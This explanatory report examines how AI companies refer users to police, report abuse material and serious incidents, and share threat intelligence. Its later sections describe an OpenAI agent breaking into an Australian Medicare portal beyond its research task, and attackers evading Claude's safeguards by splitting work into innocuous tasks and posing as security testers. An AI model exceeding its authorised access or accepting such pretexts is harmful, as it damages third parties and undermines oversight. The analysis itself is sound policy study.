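The case supports both sides. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child, and it is hard to see who else would have known. If it is false, a man lost almost two months of his life over things he typed to a chatbot. A court may eventually decide whether he broke the law, but whether he would have acted will be much harder to establish.

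The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages and left out ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the omission is serious. The same message means something different if the model had just suggested a crime story than if it had told the user to seek help and he had refused. A police officer, like a classifier, will probably judge a conversation better after reading both sides. Leaving out the replies also removes any evidence that the product made matters worse, so investigators have a reason not to let the company choose the excerpts.

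The information also passed through an American agency and a Brazilian ministry before it reached anyone who could act. Each step takes time, which an imminent risk may not allow. The direct contacts OpenAI promised Canada should shorten the route there, but they help only when the company knows where the user is, which it may not if the user hides their location.

The second case OpenAI cites is one of cyberstalking in South Palm Beach, Florida. Cyberstalking is a crime against a particular victim and may already be under way, so referring it to the police depends less on predicting what somebody will do.

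Two referrals by Anthropic, one in San Francisco and one in Florida, have also become public. As in the other cases, the charges are unproven. Referrals mostly become public when the police act, and someone whom officers visited and quickly cleared would have little reason to tell a newspaper. These few cases therefore can't show how often referrals are justified.

### Weighing silence against a needless report

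A company can fail to report someone who goes on to kill, or it can send the police to someone who was joking, writing fiction or using the chatbot as a diary. It can't eliminate both mistakes, because harmless and dangerous users sometimes write similar things.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let $p$ be the probability that the user will attack, and $q$ the chance that a referral would prevent it. Let $L$ be the harm done by the attack and $C$ the harm done by reporting a harmless person. A referral is worthwhile on these terms if

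$$p\,q\,L > (1-p)\,C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{C + qL}$$

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and a referral prevents one attack in four, the company should refer anyone with more than about a 0.4% chance of attacking. At that threshold, it would report about 250 harmless people for each attacker. If a referral prevented only one attack in 20, the threshold would rise to about 2%, or 50 harmless people for each attacker.

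These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who agree about the facts can disagree about the policy. For the families of the dead, $L$ is enormous. In their view, a user whom OpenAI had already judged too dangerous for its product was well past any reasonable threshold for reporting, and a phone call would have had very little downside.

The formula also leaves out harms to people other than the one reported. If people think a chatbot may call the police, some will stop telling it about violent thoughts, including a few who might have taken its advice to get help. The value of $q$ also depends on the number of referrals. Police can look carefully at two a day from around the world, but if OpenAI sent 200 a day, each would get less attention and important ones might be missed.

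Civil liberties groups worry most about how companies would behave if they were liable for not reporting users. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, understands the wish to hold someone responsible for Tumbler Ridge, but argues that making companies liable for not reporting private chats would undermine privacy and encourage more corporate surveillance. The incentive he describes is real, because a company that can be sued for missing an attack but not for making a needless report will report too many people and read more conversations to find them.

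*The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Canadian civil liberties group JCCF, goes further. It warns that proposals made since the attack, together with a bill to expand the state's access to personal data, could bring private conversations with AI under state surveillance. It argues more against general government monitoring than against referring one flagged user, but the two are connected because each referral begins with software that scans everyone.

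Threat assessment, the work of judging whether a particular person is moving towards violence, offers another way to look at the problem. In the 1990s, researchers at the US Secret Service distinguished making a threat from posing one. Many people who make threats never act on them, and some attackers never threaten their targets. Practitioners also pay attention to "leakage", when someone reveals violent intentions to a third party, which can now happen in a conversation with a chatbot.

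OpenAI's move from explicit plans to overall risk fits this approach fairly well. But threat assessors normally look far beyond what a person has said, asking about weapons, recent losses, and changes that relatives or teachers have noticed. An AI company's reviewers can see almost none of this beyond what is in the conversation, though that may be unusually frank. This is a reason to treat a referral as a request for someone better informed to look into the matter. A referral is a poor basis for an arrest unless the police find other evidence.

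The psychotherapist in OpenAI's court filing is a useful comparison, whatever its legal merits. A therapist knows the patient, can ask follow-up questions and can see how the patient answers. OpenAI's reviewers usually know the user only from a transcript, which supports the company's claim that its position is different. But they have an exact record of every word and can consult experts before deciding. The company has also chosen to assess whether users may commit violence, so it can't easily claim that it is unable to do so.

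### Steps short of calling the police

The decision to refer a user is difficult partly because companies have few options between banning the user and going to the police. OpenAI has begun to add intermediate steps. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A user whose account is paused has less reason to open a new one under another name than a user who is banned.

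Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence, provided they have linked their account to the teenager's. It is working on alerts for when it pauses an account. A parent can search a bedroom or call a doctor, and may know at once whether a message was a joke. But a teenager in trouble may resist linking accounts. Relatives may also be the people in danger. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge killed her mother and brother first, and the alleged target in the Brazilian case was the user's son.

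The NYU proposal suggests 988, the US suicide and crisis line, as a possible source of support for users in crisis. This would suit someone whose violent talk comes mainly from despair, and it would do less harm than a police visit if the company has misjudged the user. But it would be a weak response to someone determined to kill.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* objects that American companies make safety decisions on their own, with no Canadian regulator able to examine them. But it cautions against making police reporting the priority, because of the risks to privacy and constitutional rights. It proposes requiring companies to assess the risks of their products, publish plans to reduce them and answer to an independent enforcer.

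The NYU proposal would require chatbot providers to publish and follow a policy for escalating cases of possible violence, without imposing a general duty to monitor users. This seems a modest requirement. Canadians would have known before the Tumbler Ridge attack that OpenAI could ban someone over violence without telling the police, and they could have objected to the reporting threshold then.

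## Which reports to authorities does the law require?

When OpenAI or Anthropic tells the police that a user may be violent, it usually does so by choice. An AI company in the United States has to report users' crimes without being asked in only a few areas, chiefly the sexual exploitation of children. Federal law allows it to warn the police about a planned murder but doesn't require it to. If the police have a warrant, the company has to hand over the records the warrant covers.

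Newer laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report serious incidents involving their own models. These laws focus less on users.

### The duty to report child sexual abuse

The oldest reporting duty is in section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code. An online provider that learns of an apparent offence involving child sexual abuse material (CSAM) must report it "as soon as reasonably possible" to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs this hotline, reviews the reports and sends them to the police. If the facts suggest only that someone is planning an offence, the provider "may" report it but does not have to.

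Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and enticement, or persuading a minor into sexual activity. For providers with at least 100 million monthly users, it raised the maximum fine for knowingly failing to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first failure, and from $300,000 to $1 million for later ones. Providers must also preserve the material for a year instead of 90 days, which gives investigators more time to obtain the evidence.

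OpenAI says it reports both uploads of CSAM and requests for it, and bans the accounts. It is less clear that the law requires a report when the model refuses a request, since no image is produced. In *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), OpenAI asks US states to make such attempts clearly criminal, even when a safeguard blocks them.

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a milder response to people who use ChatGPT to look for abusive material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI shows the user a warning that points them towards help, removes the conversation and imposes a 24-hour pause. After repeated violations, it may close the account or report the user to the authorities. OpenAI therefore seems to leave some first attempts unreported, hoping that a warning will stop the user.

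A report can satisfy the law and still be of little use to investigators. If a company sends NCMEC only an image and an account number, they won't know when the user uploaded it, what else the user had tried, roughly where the user is or whether a child is in danger now. OpenAI's paper recommends including these details where available, and marking whether the image appears to be AI-generated, because a real child may need rescuing. It also recommends filing one report per user or incident, so that nobody has to connect 50 separate reports about 50 files from the same person.

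### Known images and new ones

Companies find most of this material by hash matching, which compares a short code for each upload with the codes of known images. A perceptual hash, such as Meta's PDQ, gives similar images similar codes, so the software can recognise resized or compressed copies. NCMEC supplies lists of codes, including one for AI-generated material, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. Companies therefore don't need to hold a library of the images.

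A new photograph or newly generated picture has no code on any list, so companies use classifiers to estimate whether it shows abuse.

Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them (84%), and a classifier for new material produced 2,018 (13%). Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. Anthropic does not explain the remaining 254. A company that relied on hash matching alone would miss a substantial amount of material.

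Report totals are a poor measure of how many people upload abuse images. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or file, and its total includes supplements to earlier reports. In the first half of 2024, it made 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces of content. A company that combined reports, as OpenAI advises, would appear to have less abuse on its service even if the amount of abuse had not changed.

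On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier, free to organisations it approves. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that these organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. OpenAI also published a model card, a document describing how a model works and how well it performs.

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. The share of flagged images that were abusive would rise from 10% to about 19%, which fits OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. A doubling could equally mean a rise from 1%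 to 2% or from 40% to 80%, which would leave reviewers with very different amounts of work.

Early users' results give a better idea of precision in practice, though each company measured something different. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. Even among fal's high-confidence flags, 28% were something else, so a company that forwarded every flag to NCMEC would wrongly accuse many people.

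The classifier also misses abusive images of some children more often than others. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that its main signal caught 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the model card. They caution that the test images may not be representative and that US racial categories describe appearance only crudely. They still praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, because other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards and may have the same problem.

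### Why US law doesn't require a search

Section 2258A requires a company to report only the abuse it knows about, and explicitly does not require it to monitor users or search for abuse. A company that scanned nothing would therefore have very little to report. Requiring companies to search would close this apparent loophole, but could make it harder to convict abusers.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government and its agents. It does not restrict a company that scans its own service for its own reasons, so prosecutors can usually use what the company finds. If Congress required every AI company to scan every upload, a defendant could argue that the company had acted as a government agent and searched his files without a warrant or any suspicion. A judge who agreed might exclude the evidence from the trial.

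In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one image attached to an email, and an NCMEC analyst then opened the email and three other attachments. The federal appeals court in Denver held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or was acting as the government's agent, and that opening the email was a search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google reported images its software had matched, without an employee viewing those files. The appeals court for the western states held that the police needed a warrant to open them. Another appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), so whether police need a warrant depends on where the case is heard.

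These rulings give companies a legal reason to have someone look at an image before reporting it, because the police can then generally look at the same image without a warrant. OpenAI recommends human review for a different reason, which is to prevent reports based on weak automated evidence. In both cases, human review increases the number of distressing images that reviewers have to see.

The law also makes prevention harder, because someone testing whether an image model can produce CSAM might commit a crime if it does. OpenAI wants legal protection for good-faith testing, as well as for detecting, reporting and preserving the material, but says the protection should not cover negligent or reckless conduct. Protecting testing seems sensible if the law limits who may do it and what happens to the results.

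### When a company may warn the police

A different law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, governs reports of a threat to shoot someone. It generally bars companies that provide communication or storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. One exception, in section 2702 of title 18, applies when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay.

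Under the section, a provider "may" disclose the messages. There is no penalty for withholding them, so a company that reads a credible threat and does nothing has not broken this law. The police can send an emergency request, but the company still decides whether to disclose. It doesn't have to be right about the danger, as long as its belief is honest.

The exception suits a user who says he is on his way to his former wife's house with a gun. It works much less well for a user who seems likely to become violent over several months, because nothing yet requires disclosure "without delay". To refer the second kind of user, a company would need another legal basis, such as the user's consent through its terms of service.

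OpenAI may not need an exception. Congress wrote the act with email and remote storage in mind, and an email provider carries messages between other people. A ChatGPT user writes to software that OpenAI runs, so OpenAI could argue that it is the intended recipient and may share the message. Courts have not settled the point. But OpenAI itself cited the act when it asked the judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits to keep the chat logs sealed.

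Under Section 2703, police normally need a warrant to obtain conversations, while a subpoena is enough for basic details such as a customer's name. But police can apply for a warrant only after they hear of a suspect, and if the first sign of danger is a private conversation with a chatbot, the company may be the only one that knows about it.

### Do AI companies have a therapist's duty to warn?

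Some professionals do have to act on threats. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a psychologist there that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police questioned him and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that when a patient seriously threatens someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person.

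No court is known to have extended this duty to an AI company. The question has come up in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, but the judge has not decided it.

American law doesn't normally require people to protect strangers from someone else. *Tarasoff* made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. Courts have found such relationships elsewhere, as in 2018, when California's supreme court held that universities must take reasonable steps to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. The plaintiffs' best argument is probably that OpenAI did more than carry messages, because it examined the account for signs of violence, judged it and banned the user.

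OpenAI can reply that even therapists have only a limited duty to protect others. California law limits their liability for failing to do so to cases in which the patient communicates a serious threat against "a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". Messages about gun violence that don't name anyone might not meet that test. A court that imposed a broader duty on OpenAI would hold it to a stricter standard than a psychologist.

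Plaintiffs can also argue that the product itself was defective, a claim that depends on how the product behaved and doesn't require a duty to call the police. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead, including claims of defective design. The plaintiff's 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with the company's chatbots.

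### Reporting serious AI incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable AI models to report "critical safety incidents". These include theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over the model, if either results in death or injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The last kind of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Most misuse, including most murders, falls far outside the definition of a critical safety incident.

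New York's RAISE Act requires much the same reports but gives developers less time to file them. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that the law treats as posing systemic risk. They must report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
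|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
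| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for most other harms | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |

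Companies that sign the European code commit to sending a short first report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. They can therefore report a problem before they understand its cause. Companies that haven't signed must still report under the act, but they have to decide for themselves what "undue delay" means.

California's law defines incidents mainly by their results. A developer whose model breaks into a hospital's computers may well have to report it if somebody dies as a result, but probably doesn't if nobody is hurt, even though regulators would learn nearly as much about the model from the second case.

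### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, causing no known injury. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and its task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. On 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

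The agent got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts four Australian government systems that the model reached.

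OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company had begun the review after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It told Australia on 10 September. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reported that Anthony Albanese criticised the delay. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but acknowledged it should have shared its early findings sooner.

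OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach. It had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach and 29 days before the email. A legal deadline that starts on discovery could have shortened only those 29 days. Counted from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before the email, and California's 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, 14 days before it. To shorten the first 54 days, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely as they worked.

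During those 29 days, OpenAI knew about a security flaw in a government server that the server's owner didn't know about. Anyone else who found the flaw might have been able to use it too. The main purpose of a deadline in such a case is to let the owner fix the flaw, so the owner needs a description of it much sooner than a full account of the agent's behaviour.

Speed also depends on who receives the report. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, provides for public tip-offs. Staff checked it once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the fault on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and its cyber security coordinator didn't hear about it until nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny, relaying *The Guardian*, adds that Services Australia didn't contact OpenAI for details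 until 22 September, although the company had offered a briefing. A law that named a recipient with staff on duty around the clock would have removed part of this delay, which OpenAI didn't cause.

None of the laws in the table would clearly have required a report. The breach happened outside their territories and, as far as is known, nobody was injured and the model did not deceive OpenAI. If an agent did the same to a European ministry, the code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches might apply, but only if the harm was serious enough to meet the act's definition. A rule meant to protect the owners of computer systems would need a simpler trigger, such as any unauthorised access by a developer's model. Australia's government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

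### Should companies have to report threats?

The attack in Tumbler Ridge is the main reason Canada has considered what AI companies owe the public. On 10 June 2026 the government tabled Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, the first Canadian bill to impose direct safety duties on AI chatbots. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* supports regulating chatbots. In long conversations with four of them, its researchers obtained harmful content in about a third of attempts. Claude refused every version of one request, while Google's Gemini supplied the content. The researchers conclude that each company chooses its own level of protection, which is a good argument for a legal minimum.

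That evidence concerns the safety of chatbots' responses, so it has little bearing on whether a company should have to report what its users write.

In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they become aware of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is likely to happen. The act also forbids governments to impose a general obligation to monitor users. It is uncertain how far Article 18 applies to private conversations with a chatbot, since the act covers only some of what AI companies offer. Anthropic, for example, publishes its reports under the act for "certain features" of its chatbot.

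The best argument for a duty to report threats is that companies could no longer choose to stay silent. At present, one company might call the police about a threat while another only closes the account for the same threat. A company may also hesitate to report a user if its own product's answers would embarrass it. A law could set one threshold for everyone, name the office that receives reports and protect companies that report in good faith. Supporters can point out that providers have had to report child abuse for years.

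A duty to report threats would produce a larger share of mistaken reports than a duty to report child abuse images, which weakens the comparison between the two. A trained reviewer can often tell from an image alone whether it is illegal, but judging a violent message requires predicting what someone will do.

Penalties would make this worse if they applied only to silence. Suppose a needless report costs a company $500 in staff time, while failing to report an attacker costs it $1 million. To minimise its own costs, it would report anyone whose chance of attacking was above:

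$$\frac{500}{500 + 1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.05\%$$

At that threshold, the company would report about 2,000 harmless people for each attacker. The calculation leaves out the harm to those people because the company doesn't bear it. This is the incentive behind Geist's warning that liability would encourage surveillance. Penalties for careless reports would weaken that incentive, but they would also make companies hesitate in real emergencies.

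A company that must report every threat it finds also has the opposite incentive, because it can reduce its obligations by reading less, for example by offering more customers zero data retention. Requiring companies to look for threats would bring back the constitutional problem in the United States and would mean scanning every user's conversations.

A narrow duty seems easier to defend. It would apply only after a human reviewer had confirmed a credible and imminent threat, and companies would have to publish how many reports they made. But OpenAI's reviewers decided that the Tumbler Ridge account did not meet a similar threshold, so such a law would not have required OpenAI to report it unless a regulator or court had disagreed with their judgement.

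## How does information reach national security bodies?

The laws that require AI companies to report child abuse material and serious incidents don't clearly cover a foreign spy who uses a chatbot to write malicious software, or an engineer who uses one to debug a missile. When companies report such cases, they mostly do so voluntarily. Their threat intelligence teams handle the reports, which may go to security agencies, the organisations under attack or other AI companies.

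### From a lead to a warning

Some cases start with information from outside the company. OpenAI began investigating one Russian account after a lead from Meta, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The user was writing about African politics, and some of the text appeared on Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets. Meta could see the pages and banned them, and OpenAI had access to the account that had requested the text.

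Investigators then try to establish who is behind the activity, a step called attribution. They usually have only indirect clues. OpenAI concluded that the staff of a supposed Hong Kong consultancy were probably in mainland China, because they wrote in the simplified characters used there and mostly worked mainland office hours. Another group promoted a website that called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) treats the phrase as a likely machine translation from a Slavic language.

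Clues like these identify an operator's country more easily than their employer, and a careful operator could plant false ones. The account holder may also be a victim. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political organisations for a month using stolen access keys, so the traffic blended in with the rightful owners' own. If Anthropic had given the police the customer's name, it would have accused the wrong person.

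Deciding when to ban the accounts poses the same dilemma as with a violent user, and an early ban could also alert the attackers.

### The Chinese hacking campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

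The attackers had automated most of the work. A person chose each target, and software then split the attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one break-in illustrated in Anthropic's full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was between 1% and 14%. Anthropic says it based the overall estimate on the volume and speed of requests, but it doesn't explain how it converted these into a share of the work. Some of Claude's work was worthless because it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret.

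Anthropic investigated for ten days after it detected the campaign, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinating with authorities. It doesn't say when it first warned anyone, so a victim may have heard almost at once or more than a week later. The timing matters because in another of Anthropic's illustrations, Claude needed only two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents.

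The public heard about the campaign on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic detected it. Some security specialists were sceptical. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted logs that would verify the claims, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. The Express Tribune pointed out that Anthropic had not identified the victims, disclosed how much data they lost, or released the technical evidence that would let other firms compare the attackers with known groups.

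Anthropic also publicly corrected its announcement a day later. It had written that Claude made "thousands of requests per second", when Claude had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. The mistake greatly exaggerated the speed of the attack, and readers had no data to check it against.

A month before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described something less dramatic: hackers and fraudsters using AI to make their existing methods more efficient. Both companies could be right, since each sees only its own users.

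### GTG-20006 and the value of a signature

Computer security companies often share signatures, which are patterns that let software recognise known malware. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used AI to make signatures go out of date sooner. Its agents checked whether security products detected its tools. When one did, they rewrote the tool until the product no longer recognised it. Attackers have always replaced tools that defenders discover, but this used to require skilled labour.

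Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and operations. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and they included ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It also compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, in order to reach guests with links to Ukraine. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

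Information about this group's targets should stay useful for longer than a list of its malware, which would soon lose much of its value. A drone maker that knows a foreign intelligence service is interested in it can change passwords and inspect its systems, whatever tool the attackers use next.

It is much harder to tell who received such a warning. For all the hacking cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It doesn't say whether anyone warned the hotels' suppliers, the drone companies or the North African authority. If Anthropic told only an American agency, the foreign victims would have depended on that agency to pass the warning on, as Brazil depended on the FBI for OpenAI's information about the farmer.

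Outsiders have more evidence here than they had in November 2025. Anthropic published the names of the group's malware and some technical indicators, such as server addresses, that defenders can look for in their own records. It also says that its attribution fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In July 2026, Microsoft had already published its own report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks. That report supports Anthropic's description of the method but is weaker evidence of who ordered the attacks.

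### GTG-87001 and the limits of a ban

Anthropic identified a group of engineers in northern Yemen, GTG-87001, who were working on three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The engineers used Claude Code in place of human programmers to develop the software that steers and stabilises a missile. They ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code.

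Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The engineers hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed their purpose. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests got through or how much of the useful work they accounted for. Claude was evidently still of some use to the group, because its members kept coming back.

They test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours they asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic had therefore not cut off their access before the launch. It has no evidence that they went on to field a working weapon.

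Anthropic eventually banned the accounts and shared information with "public- and private-sector partners". By then the engineers had built simulation tools that run offline and need neither Claude nor commercial engineering software. A ban can't remove code from their computers or erase what they had learned. Anthropic writes that when it "disrupted" a weapons operation, it banned every linked account and so shut down the whole operation. In this case that can be true only of the part that depended on Claude.

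The information may therefore have been more useful than the ban. Governments and United Nations panels have usually learned about such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, often after someone has used the weapon. Anthropic could report this programme's aims and a failed test during development. But Anthropic acknowledges that it saw only part of the programme, and aims described to a chatbot do not show that a weapon exists. An agency would need to compare the account with satellite images, intercepted shipments or other evidence before relying on it.

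### What OpenAI publishes

Most of the cases in OpenAI's 2026 threat reports involve propaganda or fraud, which leave public traces. In the most revealing case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

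The refusal had not stopped the campaign, but OpenAI got an inside account of it when the user returned. Other reports from the same user described "cyber special operations" with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI then searched the internet for the hashtags in the Takaichi report and found them next to cartoons that hardly anyone had viewed, on accounts that had mostly appeared in late October. Other researchers can look for the same posts, so this case is easier to check than a break-in at an unnamed ministry, although they still have to take OpenAI's word for the link to the user.

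OpenAI often acknowledges the limits of its attribution. It could not determine how a few people in Israel were connected with the Russians who promoted a supposed institute there. In another case, the Russian operators of a fake research centre recruited staff in Latin America who seem not to have known whom they worked for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that the staff did their research "in good faith". If a company gave a security service a list of the centre's staff without that context, it could put innocent people under suspicion.

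Neither company says much about whom it warns. OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), doesn't mention notifying any authority, and neither does its August report on the Russian institute. OpenAI may still have notified one. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI shared information with "the relevant authorities" in the October cases.

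| Case | Company, date of report | Whom the company says it told | When it told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hacking campaign | Anthropic, November 2025 | Authorities, industry partners and affected organisations | During a ten-day investigation |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Anthropic, September 2026 | Authorities and industry partners, where appropriate | Not stated |
| GTG-87001, missile software | Anthropic, September 2026 | Public- and private-sector partners | Not stated |
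| Chinese campaigns about AI and tariffs | OpenAI, June 2026 | Nobody mentioned | Not stated |
| Russian-promoted institute | OpenAI, August 2026 | Nobody mentioned | Not stated |
| Russian and Iranian false fronts | OpenAI, October 2026 | The relevant authorities | Not stated |

None of these descriptions names an agency or even a country. They also leave out whether the recipients got whole conversations or only a summary with some account details, and whether anyone acted on them. Reports can also appear months after the company stopped the activity. Anthropic's report of 10 September covers activity that the company had stopped as early as the previous December, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

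Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because naming an agency could expose an investigation and naming a victim could invite further attacks. But the companies could publish how many cases they pass to governments each year, and the typical delay, without endangering anyone.

### A nuclear classifier built without sharing secrets

Governments also give AI companies information. This is hardest with nuclear weapons, because the people who know which questions are dangerous may not be allowed to explain why. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. It then worked with Anthropic on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

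The NNSA could not share classified information, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA. The NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the process.

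In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its decisions were correct. These figures reveal the make-up of the test. If $h$ is the share of harmful prompts, the only errors are the 5.2% of them that the classifier missed, so

$$1 - 0.052\,h = 0.962, \quad\text{which gives}\quad h \approx 0.73$$

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas hardly any real conversations are. The result of zero false positives is therefore based on fairly few harmless prompts, about 80 if there were 300 prompts in total. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless nuclear questions would still have an almost one in ten chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

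The classifier produced some false positives when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. Hierarchical summarisation, which reviews many flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of current events. The only successful detection that Anthropic describes involved its own testers, who didn't know that the classifier was running and triggered it with deliberately worrying prompts. This shows that the classifier works outside the original test, but gives little evidence of how well it would detect someone trying to hide.

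If the NNSA left some warning signs off the list because they were too secret, Anthropic's engineers would not know what the classifier was missing. The NNSA could test for such gaps itself, but it could not fully explain the failures to Anthropic, so the gaps would be hard for either side to fix.

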